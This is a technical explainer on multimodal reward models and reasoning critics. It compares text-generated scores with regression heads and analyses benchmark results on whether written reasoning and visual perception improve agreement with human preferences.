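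The results on long videos are more informative because they compare each model with itself. On the longest 10% of videos in each benchmark, VR-Thinker's accuracy was 0.8 to 0.9 points below its overall accuracy, and UnifiedReward-Think's was 2.3 to 4.0 points below. Wang and colleagues also replaced the frames VR-Thinker selected with random ones from the same videos, and accuracy dropped, so the benefit depends on which frames the model selects, not just on how many it gets.

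A judgment took 7.6 seconds on one GPU, compared with 5.4 seconds for UnifiedReward-Think with 8 frames and 10.3 seconds with 32.

### Why take the score out of the text?

VideoScore2 and VR-Thinker both generate their verdicts as text. The older alternative is a regression head. *VideoScore* (2024), the predecessor of VideoScore2, came in a text-generating version and a regression version, neither of which reasoned before scoring. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced DeScore in *Think, then Score*, combining written reasoning with a regression head. They see three faults in generating the score as text.

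The training loss for text has no direct gradient on the score's value. If the correct score is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether the remaining probability is on 4 or on 1. The loss treats the scores as unrelated labels. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient on each score has a direction and a size:

gradient on the preferred video's score = −(1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))), with the opposite sign for the other video.

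The size is 0.31 if the preferred video leads by 0.8 and 0.69 if it trails by 0.8, so training pushes harder in the right direction when the preferred video trails. Critics that generate text can partly avoid this fault. For instance, VideoScore2's graded reward is higher for a near miss than for a large miss.

The reasoning and the score also share one GRPO reward, so it is unclear which of them caused a high or low reward. Suppose a critique correctly notes that a mug vanishes but then gives the video a score of 5. The low reward makes both the accurate observation and the wrong score less likely.

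The third fault is noisy updates. Each token contributes to a GRPO update, and Wang and colleagues argue that these contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add and the noise grows with the length of the text. Their proof assumes that a critique's advantage doesn't depend on its tokens, in which case GRPO would learn nothing on average. The proof also omits the division by text length in their own GRPO formula. With that division, the same argument would imply that the variance shrinks as the text grows.

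Their training curves are better evidence. Accuracy rose smoothly under the Bradley-Terry loss but fluctuated under GRPO. VideoScore2's accuracy also fluctuated after step 300, between 42.0% and 45.1%, although some of that variation is chance because the test set has only 500 videos.

### How DeScore works

DeScore, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, judges one video at a time, sampled at 2 frames per second. It first works out what the prompt requires, then describes the video and rates its subject, dynamics, camera work, environment and style from 0 to 2. DeScore then adds a learned query token after this reasoning. The model processes the token together with the video, prompt and reasoning, and a regression head computes the final score from the result.

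For each of 22,000 training pairs, human annotators chose the video that better matched its prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the reasoning for the cold start, and the team kept only reasoning that favoured the video the annotators had chosen. The team then trained the VLM and the scoring head together on the Bradley-Terry loss.

During this stage, the team randomly removed the reasoning from some examples, so that the head had to score the video from the frames and prompt alone. Without this masking, the head could learn to copy the opinion in the reasoning. Written reasoning had already raised accuracy in the cold start, and masking raised it further, from 65.4% to 67.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench and from 63.6% to 68.5% on GenAI-Bench, both excluding ties. Masking also shifted some of the query token's attention from the reasoning to the video, judging by the tokens it attended to most.

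The second stage trains the reasoning and the score with separate losses:

L = L_GRPO + 0.005 × L_BT.

DeScore writes eight critiques for each video. The GRPO part of training rewards correct format, ratings that match the labels on the five aspects, and length. Critiques of 2,000 tokens or more get the full length reward. The Bradley-Terry part compares the scores that follow the preferred video's critiques with those for the rejected video. A coefficient of 0.005 balances the sizes of the two gradients. The reasoning still gets noisy updates, and the length reward encourages long critiques, but the score also has a direct training signal.

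### What happens without the Bradley-Terry term?

The developers tested versions of DeScore on their own pairs and on two outside benchmarks. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which they call VideoGen-Bench, they used only the labels for text alignment. The figures are accuracies, without ties for the outside benchmarks:

| Version | Own test pairs | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
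| Cold start, then GRPO alone | 69.1% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| No cold start, GRPO and Bradley-Terry | 72.0% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Complete | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Score generated as text | 68.3% | 69.7% | 71.2% |

After the cold start, dropping the Bradley-Terry term and training with GRPO alone lowers accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench from 76.8% to 64.8%, which is worse than stopping after the cold start. Wang and colleagues think that GRPO improved the reasoning while the score lost its calibration. That seems plausible, since GRPO changes the VLM's internal representations but provides no training signal for the scoring head to adapt to them. On the other two test sets, however, GRPO alone still improved on the cold start.

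The version that generates its verdict as text also did 5 to 7 points worse than the complete model. However, it compares two videos instead of scoring one, and it trained on additional data. The comparison therefore supports separating the score from the text, but doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that change.

Comparisons with other teams' models are less certain. Wang and colleagues measured VideoScore2 at 49.7% on VideoGen-RewardBench's text-alignment labels, while He and colleagues had reported 60.6% on the same labels. Both teams got about 72% for VideoReward, so the difference probably comes from how they ran VideoScore2 or handled ties in its scores.

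DeScore also covers less of what distinguishes video from images. It mainly checks whether a video matches the prompt and may miss implausible motion and visual artifacts, according to its developers. A video of a mug floating to the shelf could therefore score well if the prompt only asked for the mug to end up there.

### When the reasoning is poor

Suppose a video shows four mugs and one disappears for a second, but VideoScore2 writes in its critique that all four stay in place. It writes its scores straight after the critique and would probably rate the video as physically consistent, because it was trained on analyses that GPT-5-mini had edited to fit their scores. A low score is still possible, since the model's input also includes the frames.

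If the disappearance fell between VR-Thinker's first frames, the model may be able to correct the claim by requesting more frames from that part of the video, provided its reasoning identifies a possible gap. If it already had the right frames and misread them, it is less likely to request more, and the false claim can stay in its summary after any retrieved frames are gone.

DeScore's head can give a low score despite the false claim because masking trained it to use the video directly. Wang and colleagues call this error tolerance and show examples in which DeScore ranks videos correctly after imperfect reasoning while UnifiedReward-Think fails. They chose these examples themselves and didn't measure how often this happens. But the head can also disregard accurate reasoning, and a critique that the score doesn't have to follow is less useful as an explanation. A reader who sees a low score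 next to the claim that four mugs stay on the shelf can't tell from the text what went wrong.

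## Does written reasoning improve agreement with people?

Developers of reasoning critics often say that reasoning makes verdicts more accurate. This covers three separate claims:

- Training on written reasoning improves a critic's judgment, even if the critic later answers without writing anything.
- Writing the reasoning out at judging time improves the verdict.
- Critics agree with people more often than scalar models do.

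If the benefit comes from training, the reward model can score without writing a critique first, which saves most of the computation. This matters to anyone who needs millions of scores.

### The same critic with and without its text

Wang and colleagues tested UnifiedReward-Think in two modes, once reasoning at length before each verdict and once answering directly. They also ran GRPO on the original UnifiedReward without any reasoning, so that it learned from its verdicts alone. The figures are accuracies in percent, without ties for generated images and videos:

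| Version | Answers about images (VL-RewardBench, overall) | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (GenAI-Bench) | Generated videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward, GRPO without reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, reasoning first | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |

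Writing out the reasoning adds 0.6 or 0.7 points on every test. Without it, the model still achieves 5.6 of the 6.3 points gained over UnifiedReward on VL-RewardBench and 4.4 of the 5.1 on GenAI-Bench's videos, but only about half of the much smaller gain on VideoGen-RewardBench.

Differences this small are hard to tell from chance. If the two modes give different verdicts on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points on the 1,250 pairs of VL-RewardBench (√(0.1 / 1,250)) and about 0.2 points on the 26,500 pairs of VideoGen-RewardBench. On that assumption, only the VideoGen-RewardBench result clearly exceeds chance, though all four differences go the same way, which is some evidence of a real effect.

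The published totals don't match the accuracies for VL-RewardBench's three groups. Recalculating the totals from those accuracies gives the four versions about 62.6%, 63.5%, 70.3% and 71.8%. On these figures, the text adds 1.5 points of the 9.2-point total gain, which is still a small share.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic has internalised its reasoning and uses it even when it doesn't write it out. But the version without reasoning also skipped the cold start on GPT-4o's critiques and the rejection sampling, so the critic's better direct answers could simply come from GPT-4o's judgments or from practice on more labelled examples. A model trained on the same examples with verdicts only would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

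The results also change when ties are counted. UnifiedReward could call a tie, but the data later used to train UnifiedReward-Think contained none. With ties included, UnifiedReward scored higher than UnifiedReward-Think answering directly, by 60.7% to 57.8% on GenAI-Bench's videos, 54.8% to 54.1% on generated images, and 66.6% to 64.9% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

Wang and colleagues don't report the reasoning mode's accuracy with ties included, but it can be roughly estimated. If the direct mode never calls a tie, its accuracies with and without ties on GenAI-Bench's videos imply that people judged about 29% of the pairs to be ties. A reasoning mode that always names a winner would then score about 58% with ties included, still below UnifiedReward. The loss comes from training data without ties rather than from reasoning itself, but the critic still gets worse at recognizing ties as it gets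 better at picking winners.

### Replacing the critique with a stock sentence

Gambashidze and colleagues tested the value of the text more directly by replacing it with the sentence "I have finished thinking". These are the full results on their 5,139 pairs from newer generators:

| Critic | With its reasoning | With the stock sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 72% | 73% |
| GRPO with a listener | 76% | 70% |

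The ordinary critic's reasoning made no measurable difference to its accuracy, while the listener-trained critic lost six points without its text.

Six points probably overstates the benefit of written reasoning, because the listener-trained critic did worse than the ordinary one when both had only the stock sentence. A developer choosing between the two would compare the best result with reasoning, 76%, with the best result without it, 73%. The benefit is then about three points, and it appeared only when the critic was trained in a way that encouraged it to rely on what it wrote.

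Results from other critics are closer to the small effect in UnifiedReward-Think. ImageDoctor did almost as well when it skipped its reasoning. Z-Reward's student model, which writes no reasoning, scored 88.6%, compared with 89.6% for its larger teacher, which reasons first.

### Does it help to reason several times?

If a critique can change a critic's verdict, several critiques of the same pair should sometimes lead to different verdicts, and combining them should remove some errors. Gambashidze and colleagues averaged the scores from three runs on ImageReward's test set. This raised accuracy from 67.2% to 67.4% for the ordinary critic and from 67.4% to 67.7% for the listener-trained one.

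If every run had an independent 67.2% chance of being right on each pair, a majority of three would be right about 75% of the time. The actual gain is far smaller, so the runs must mostly repeat the same errors. Label noise is part of the reason, because no number of runs can correct a wrong label. But Gambashidze and colleagues also found little benefit from majority voting on images from newer generators. The critic's first reading of the images may largely determine both its critique and its verdict.

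### Reasoning with the same scoring head

UnifiedReward-Think and the listener study both concern critics that generate their verdicts as text. DeScore, which scores videos with a regression head, allows a different comparison. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, also trained a version that goes from the video and prompt straight to the score. It used the same base model, the same 22,000 pairs and the same settings as DeScore's cold start. These are accuracies without ties for the two outside benchmarks, where the VideoGen-RewardBench labels cover only fit to the prompt:

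| Version | Own test pairs | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning | 61.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| Reasoning, randomly hidden during training | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |

Reasoning added 2.7 points on the team's own pairs and 5.1 and 6.5 on the outside benchmarks. This is better evidence for reasoning than the other studies offer, because so little else changed. But the gains combine the effects of reasoning during training and reasoning during judging. The ablation could have separated these effects by also reporting how the model trained with hidden reasoning scored the test videos without writing any text.

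On the team's own pairs, hiding the reasoning during some of the training helped by 4.1 points, more than adding the reasoning had. The score was most accurate when the head could use the critique without depending on it. The listener had almost the opposite effect, making the critic depend more on its text. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since DeScore's head still has access to the video after the critique and has its own training loss.

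The version without reasoning is a weak baseline, though, because it scores less than nine points above chance. VideoReward, a scalar model trained on about 182,000 human comparisons, reached 72.8% on GenAI-Bench and 72.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench in the same team's tests. The finished DeScore reached 76.5% and 76.8% with far fewer human labels. Written reasoning may therefore partly replace labelled data. A critique that mentions the camera movement or a missing object gives the model more specific information to learn from than a label that records only which video was preferred.

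### Why do figures for one model differ?

Any wider comparison of critics with scalar models has to combine numbers from several papers, and these can disagree badly about a single model. UnifiedReward-Think has these accuracies, all without ties where ties exist:

| Measured by | Test set | What the labels or scores cover | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developers | VideoGen-RewardBench | Overall quality | 80.5% |
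| DeScore's developers | VideoGen-RewardBench | Fit to the prompt | 58.2% |
| Its developers | GenAI-Bench (videos) | Overall preference | 82.3% |
| DeScore's developers | GenAI-Bench (videos) | Overall preference | 70.9% |
| Su and colleagues | ImageRewardDB | A separate score for each image | 53.6% |

The two results on VideoGen-RewardBench measure different things. DeScore's developers used only the labels for how well each video fits the prompt. They used alignment scores from the models that produce them, but UnifiedReward-Think outputs only an overall winner, so they compared that with the labels for fit. If one video is beautiful but lacks a mug described in the prompt, and the other is plain but correct, UnifiedReward-Think can pick the video people prefer overall and still be marked wrong.

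This could account for the whole gap. Suppose the overall winner is also the better match to the prompt in 63% of pairs, and the critic's errors are unrelated to whether the two labels agree. A critic that is right about the overall winner 80.5% of the time would then match the labels for fit in

0.805 × 0.63 + 0.195 × 0.37 ≈ 0.58

of pairs. The 63% is only an assumption, chosen to show that no loss of ability is needed to explain the lower score.

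The gap on GenAI-Bench is harder to explain. The two teams' figures differ by at most 1.4 points for VideoScore, VisionReward and VideoReward, but by 8.6 points for UnifiedReward (77.2% and 68.6%) and 11.4 points for UnifiedReward-Think. VR-Thinker's developers measured 80.4% for UnifiedReward-Think, much closer to its own developers' result. DeScore's developers probably ran these two models in a way that lowered their scores, perhaps because of the prompts or the number of frames.

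The lowest figure comes from prompting UnifiedReward-Think to rate one image at a time, although it had learned only to compare two. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* because they wanted reward models that score images individually, since selecting the best of many images by comparing pairs is unwieldy. The model usually gave a rating, with occasional format errors, but they describe the ratings as poorly calibrated and didn't use the model in their later experiments.

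Coarse ratings can also lower accuracy by producing ties. If a critic gave both images the same rating in 20% of pairs and was right on 67% of the others, its accuracy would be 53.6% with ties counted as errors and 63.6% with each tie counted as half right. The result is a good reason not to use a pairwise critic to rate single images, but it isn't evidence that reasoning made the critic worse at comparing them.

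Some discrepancies arise within a single paper. *BaseReward* lists an overall accuracy of 41.2% for LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench, but the three group accuracies in the same row average about 46% when weighted by group size. It also reports 61.7%, 64.5% and 67.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, in three different tables, for what appears to be the same scalar model. Gaps of a few points between papers therefore mean little. Comparisons within one table are safer, provided the study used each model as its developers intended.

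### Critics against scalar models

The most direct comparison of designs is also in *BaseReward*. Its developers trained different kinds of reward model for answers about images, each from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs. Where a design needed written reasoning to imitate, they had GPT-4o generate it. The figures are averages over the categories of each benchmark:

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
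|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Critique, then a scoring head | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Verdict only, no preference training | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Verdict only, trained | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Long reasoning, imitation only | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 82.2% |

The fully trained reasoning critic is R1-Reward. It shares a first author with the scalar model, so it is unlikely to be a badly tuned baseline. It scored 17.7 points higher than the scalar model on Multimodal RewardBench and 4.2 points lower on VL-RewardBench.

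Adding reasoning can lower accuracy. On VL-RewardBench, the critic trained only to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning scored nine points lower than the model trained to give a verdict alone. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss but left the critic 1.7 points behind. The design that writes a critique and then uses a scoring head did worst of the trained models on both benchmarks. *BaseReward* attributes this to the poor quality of the critiques, and notes that the original MM-RLHF model did slightly better with critiques based on human annotations.

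The scalar model's lead on VL-RewardBench depends on its scoring head. It averaged 75.6% with a head made of two layers and a nonlinear function between them, but only 70.3%, slightly below R1-Reward, with the usual single linear layer. Changing the head therefore affected the score more than choosing between a scalar model and a reasoning critic.

The opposite results on the two benchmarks may be due to where the training data came from. The sources of the 200,000 training pairs included VLFeedback, RLHF-V and MM-RLHF, and VL-RewardBench draws partly on the first two. The scalar design also did better on MM-RLHF's own test pairs, scoring 89.4% against R1-Reward's 80.6%. The critic was far ahead on Multimodal RewardBench, which was assembled and labelled separately.

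Scalar models may thus do better on familiar kinds of examples, and reasoning critics on unfamiliar ones. DeScore's results are consistent with this, since reasoning helped more on outside benchmarks than on the team's own pairs. But the critics in the *BaseReward* comparison also learned from text by GPT-4o, while the scalar model learned only from preferences. Some of the critics' advantage on unfamiliar examples could therefore come from GPT-4o's knowledge.

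With enough data, a scalar model can overtake the critics on VL-RewardBench. The finished BaseReward model learned from 2.8 million pairs, 14 times as many as in the comparison of designs. These are its results beside other published ones:

| Model | Design | Overall | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward (7B) | Scalar | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| MSRL (8B) | Critic | not given here | 75.9% |
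| UnifiedReward-Think (7B) | Critic | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| R1-Reward (7B) | Critic | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward (7B) | Scalar | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose VLM | 66.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose VLM | 65.8% | 62.4% |

The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current ones can do. The size of the gap between models also depends on which average is used. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* trails UnifiedReward-Think by 8.0 points on overall accuracy but by only 2.3 on the average of the groups. It scored 84.7% on general requests, 62.5% on hallucination and 62.9% on reasoning, and general requests are the smallest group, so they count for more in the group average than in overall accuracy.

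The extra data did not bring the same success on Multimodal RewardBench. A scalar model trained on BaseReward's seven training datasets scored 72.6%, almost ten points below R1-Reward. So neither design scores higher on every benchmark for answers about images. *BaseReward* favors the scalar design partly for its speed, which matters when a reward model has to score every output during reinforcement learning.

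For generated images, the best scalar models and critics score almost the same on ImageReward's test set. Su and colleagues tested HPSv3, a 7-billion-parameter scalar model, and it scored 66.8%. Their own 2-billion-parameter scalar model, trained on about a tenth as many preference pairs, scored 66.3%. Gambashidze and colleagues measured 66.8% for the scalar HPSv2.1, 66.9% for a VLM after ordinary supervised training, and 67.2% to 67.4% for their reasoning critics.

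This set's labels are too noisy to distinguish the designs. Gambashidze and colleagues cite an accuracy of 65.3% for a single human judge, which is lower than that of any of these models. A model can be more accurate than an individual person because it learns what people tend to prefer on average, but reasoning would not let it predict one person's quirks.

Reasoning without preference training is of little use on the same test. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.4% when Gambashidze and colleagues had it reason about the images. The trained models scored 11 or 12 points higher, and differed far less from one another.

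### Which judgments benefit?

The benefit varies much more between kinds of judgment than the averages suggest. *BaseReward*'s comparison of designs has the most detailed breakdown for answers about images. In the table, "verdict only" is the trained version, and "reasoning" is R1-Reward:

| What the pairs test | Scalar | Verdict only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (VL-RewardBench) | 78.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% |
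| General requests (VL-RewardBench) | 79.8% | 77.1% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning (VL-RewardBench) | 68.6% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| Correctness | 65.1% | 63.6% | 77.5% |
| Preference | 62.1% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics | 78.5% | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Coding | 49.3% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Safety and bias | 42.9% | 75.3% | 99.6% |
| Visual question answering | 84.3% | 83.9% | 86.5% |

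Another table in the paper swaps R1-Reward's figures for general requests and reasoning, but they differ by only a point.

Judgments about whether an answer describes an image accurately were among those that improved most. R1-Reward was 8.5 points ahead of the verdict-only model on hallucination pairs. Most of UnifiedReward-Think's improvement was also on these pairs, and it kept 12.4 of the 14.6 points when it answered without writing a critique first. Improvement on these pairs makes some sense, because a critic that goes through an answer claim by claim has to check the image for each object the answer mentions.

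Scalar models, which write no critique, can also make such gains. *BaseReward* trained scalar models on single datasets. One trained on 83,000 pairs scored 92.4% on the hallucination pairs, and another trained on a larger dataset scored 95.5%. The models may have learned to use the images better, or the training pairs may resemble the test pairs closely enough for the models to recognise the style of a hallucinated answer. The second model scored only 62.3% on correctness in Multimodal RewardBench, which suggests that its skill was rather narrow.

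Long written reasoning didn't consistently help on problems that people solve in steps. R1-Reward beat the verdict-only model by 7.0 points on mathematics and 24.1 on coding, but it was slightly worse on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs. UnifiedReward-Think gained only 0.9 points over its base on those pairs.

The large gap on safety seems to come mostly from training data. The scalar model scored 42.9%, below chance, so it often preferred the unsafe answer, but a scalar model trained on one text-only dataset scored 94.7%. On coding, however, none of the single-dataset scalar models reported in *BaseReward* came near R1-Reward's 79.6%, and *BaseReward* suggests that specialised data would be needed.

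There is no clean test of whether reasoning helps with counting. The nearest evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who showed models an image with two descriptions, one correct and one wrong, and checked whether the correct one got the higher score. On one counting test, UnifiedReward-Think scored 63.2% and the original UnifiedReward 59.5%. On another, UnifiedReward-Think scored 64.0% and the original 71.8%. These results have the same weakness as the 53.6% on ImageRewardDB, because UnifiedReward-Think had to rate each description separately. Still, they give no sign that reasoning at length makes a critic count reliably.

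Written reasoning usually brings only a small measured improvement in matching people's taste. UnifiedReward-Think improved by 1.6 points on generated images, and writing out the reasoning at judging time contributed 0.6 of that. On ImageReward's test set, all the trained designs score similarly. The listener study gained about three points, but on pairs with clearer labels, where there was more room to improve. That test also doesn't separate taste from fit to the prompt, so a critic could have gained by noticing missing objects.

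Evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning helps reward models match people's preferences between written answers. R1-Reward beat the verdict-only model by 9.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench's preference pairs but lost to it by 12.3 on VL-RewardBench's general requests. Both sets compare answers that may differ in helpfulness or style. Writing an argument can tilt the verdict towards whichever quality is easiest to describe, such as completeness, which may or may not be the quality that decided the label.

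UnifiedReward-Think gained 5.1 points on GenAI-Bench's videos, more than on any other generated material, but the labels record which video people preferred overall, so the gain may not reflect better judgment of motion. Again, only 0.7 points of it came from writing out reasoning at judging time. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which has longer and sharper videos, the gain was 1.2 points. DeScore's gains on that benchmark were larger, but they concern how well the videos fit the prompt.

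Results are less encouraging on tests that measure movement more directly. VideoScore2 writes an analysis before it scores, yet on physical consistency it was only 0.2 points ahead of its predecessor, which writes none. A model given two frames a second may have too little evidence of how something moved, however long it reasons.

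## How does a misperception become a wrong verdict?

Sound reasoning can't save a verdict that rests on a false observation. Suppose a photograph shows five mugs on a shelf, one of them half hidden behind a jug, and someone asks how many there are. Answer A is "Five." Answer B is "There are four mugs, all red and lined up by size." A critic could go wrong like this:

1. It misses the half-hidden mug and takes the number to be four.
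2. It writes that the image shows four mugs.
3. It compares both answers with that sentence. B matches it and A doesn't.
4. It calls A inaccurate and chooses B.

The critic made its only mistake in the first step. The written count doesn't show how unsure the critic was. If it gave "four" a probability of 0.55 and "five" a probability of 0.45, the critique still contains only one count, and the rest of the text builds on it.

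A long critique has many chances to include a misperception. Suppose a critique makes eight independent observations, each with a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all eight are correct is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about one critique in three would contain at least one false observation. With twenty observations, only 36% of critiques would be free of errors. Real errors probably cluster, because a blurry photograph can cause several at once. At the same average accuracy, clustering would leave more critiques free of errors.

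A false observation doesn't always change the verdict. The critic may misread a detail that is irrelevant to the question, or one that both answers describe the same way. One answer may also be so far ahead that losing a point or two makes no difference. In the example above, if each false observation had a one in five chance of flipping the verdict, the chance that none of the eight observations flipped it would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)⁸, or about 92%. Counting questions don't have this margin for error, because the whole verdict depends on one number.

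### Seeing correctly and still choosing wrongly

The mug example assumes that a judge bases its verdict on what it sees, an assumption that Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Like the other studies in this section, theirs includes VLMs not trained as critics, so "judge" here means any VLM that gives verdicts.

They compare three descriptions of an image v: the facts that people have verified, π\*(v), what the judge perceives, π_judge(v), and what an answer r claims, π_r(v). Let r_c be a correct answer, r_p a version of it with false visual claims, and s the judge's score. The judge makes a perceptual judgment error when

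s(r_p) ≥ s(r_c), although π_{r_p}(v) ≠ π\*(v).

A tie counts as an error, since the judge should have penalised the false claims. Park and colleagues then divide the errors according to what the judge perceives:

- **Insufficient perception:** π_judge(v) ≠ π\*(v). The judge has the facts wrong too.
- **Response anchoring:** π_judge(v) = π\*(v). The judge has the facts right but still fails to prefer the correct answer.

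To measure both, they took correct answers to questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge and altered visual details such as colours, counts and positions, keeping the style and the reasoning. For example, "There are five mugs and two are blue, so three are not" might become "There are six mugs and two are blue, so four are not". The judge compared the two versions. Park and colleagues also put the visual question to the judge directly, and used its answer as a stand-in for what it perceives. These are shares of all pairs:

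| Judge | All errors | Direct answer also wrong | Direct answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose VLM, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B is a critic that learned to judge from text alone. Each made more than half of its judging errors on questions it could answer itself. Better visual perception alone would therefore leave many of these errors uncorrected.

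A misperception may still be more likely than a correct perception to lead to a wrong verdict, because the table covers only the pairs that the judges got wrong. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the direct question correctly for 80% of all pairs. It would then misjudge 16.4 / 80, or about 21%, of those pairs and 14.0 / 20, or 70%, of the rest. Anchoring would account for more errors only because correct perception is more common.

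Park and colleagues also made answers with both false visual details and faulty reasoning. The untrained judge and Flex-Judge picked the correct answer over these more than 80% of the time. When only the visual details were false, their accuracy fell by over ten percentage points. A judge can catch faulty reasoning without looking at the image, so a benchmark with many badly argued wrong answers can make a judge's vision look better than it is.

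### How good a test is the direct question?

A direct question is an imperfect measure of what a judge perceived while judging. "How many mugs are there?" specifies what to look for. In a comparison, the same model has to read two long answers and select which details to check. It might count the mugs correctly when asked but never count them during the comparison. Park and colleagues would classify that as response anchoring, although the judge may not have perceived the number of mugs while comparing the answers.

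Lucky guesses have a similar effect. Suppose that whenever Qwen2.5-VL-7B misperceived an image and misjudged the pair, it still had a one in four chance of guessing correctly when asked the question directly. The measured 14.0% would then be three-quarters of the true figure, 18.7%, and response anchoring would account for 11.8% of pairs instead of 16.4%. The measurement can also err in the other direction, because some questions in the benchmark need mathematics or background knowledge, and a judge can get these wrong even if it sees everything correctly.

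The altered answers also differ from the correct ones in more than visual details. In the training set that Park and colleagues built with this method, the instructions require each altered answer to reach a different final answer. A judge could therefore reject it by solving the problem and comparing results, without checking any intermediate details. This makes the failures more striking, but it also means the test doesn't measure only how well a judge checks visual details.

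The term "response anchoring" describes a pattern in the results that several mechanisms could produce. The judge may adopt the answer's description of the image, detect a false detail but give it too little weight, or favor the answer's writing style.

### The pull of the more informative answer

Other evidence points to the last of these. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. One answer correctly states that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims it is carved into the bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, yet when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the name couldn't be determined.

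To find out how common this is, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail. GPT-4o didn't see the image. They then compared two groups of pairs, those in which people preferred the more informative answer and those in which people preferred the other one. They also tried two ways of making the judge look at the image before its verdict. These are GPT-4o's own accuracies as a judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

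| What GPT-4o does before its verdict | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Answers the question itself | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| Corrects both answers against the image and merges them | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

A judge that couldn't see the image and had no bias would be right about half the time in every group. GPT-4o scored 26.3%, well below that, so something drew it towards the wrong answer. Length explains only part of this. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between the two groups shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

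Labelling errors inflate this gap. With the benchmark's mix of pairs, if 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a judge that made no mistakes would still seem about 19 points worse on the less informative answers. This is because wrong labels make up a larger share of the smaller group. However, Zou and colleagues corrected labels by hand before testing, and the 59-point gap is far larger than a 10% error rate would produce.

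The other rows of the table show how much visual knowledge GPT-4o had not been using. Having it correct the two answers before judging them raised its overall accuracy by 9.3 points without any training, so it could find many of the false claims when told to look for them. Having it answer the question itself first added 5.5 points in the hardest group but lowered accuracy overall. Its own answer was short, and it rejected correct details in the candidates that its answer had left out. Even with corrected answers to compare against, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer.

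Zou and colleagues also removed the image. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench for every model they tested this way. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained a point on MLLM-as-a-Judge. They describe the judges as nearly blind to images, but accuracy can change little even when many verdicts change. If removing the image turned 12% of verdicts from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 3 points, though 21% of verdicts had changed.

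### Is perception a bigger obstacle than reasoning?

*VL-RewardBench* (Li et al.) concludes that judges struggle more with basic perception than with reasoning. It groups the perception pairs by the visual detail they test, including existence (531 pairs), recognition of what or where something is (184), and counting (60). Judges erred on more than 67% of the existence and recognition pairs, compared with an average of 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs.

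The selection described earlier explains part of this difference, since only the perception pairs were limited to those that four small VLMs all misjudged. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four, so its 80.9% largely reflects its use in building the test. The Gemini models tested were right more than 95% of the time on pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task.

The error rates don't show that the judges misperceived the images, because Li and colleagues sorted pairs by the detail in dispute and didn't ask the judges about it directly. A judge that prefers an answer mentioning a mirror that isn't in the photograph may have perceived a mirror there too, or it may have accepted the answer's claim without checking. Park and colleagues' results suggest that both happen often. The claims that perception is the bottleneck and that judges don't use what they see can therefore both describe the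 same wrong verdicts.

GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the selection, was less accurate than chance on existence pairs. Uncertainty about the image alone can't produce that. The cause could be an expectation that all the models share, such as that a bathroom has a mirror, or a preference for how the false answer is written. Length is an unlikely cause because the benchmark's preferred and rejected answers are about equally long on average.

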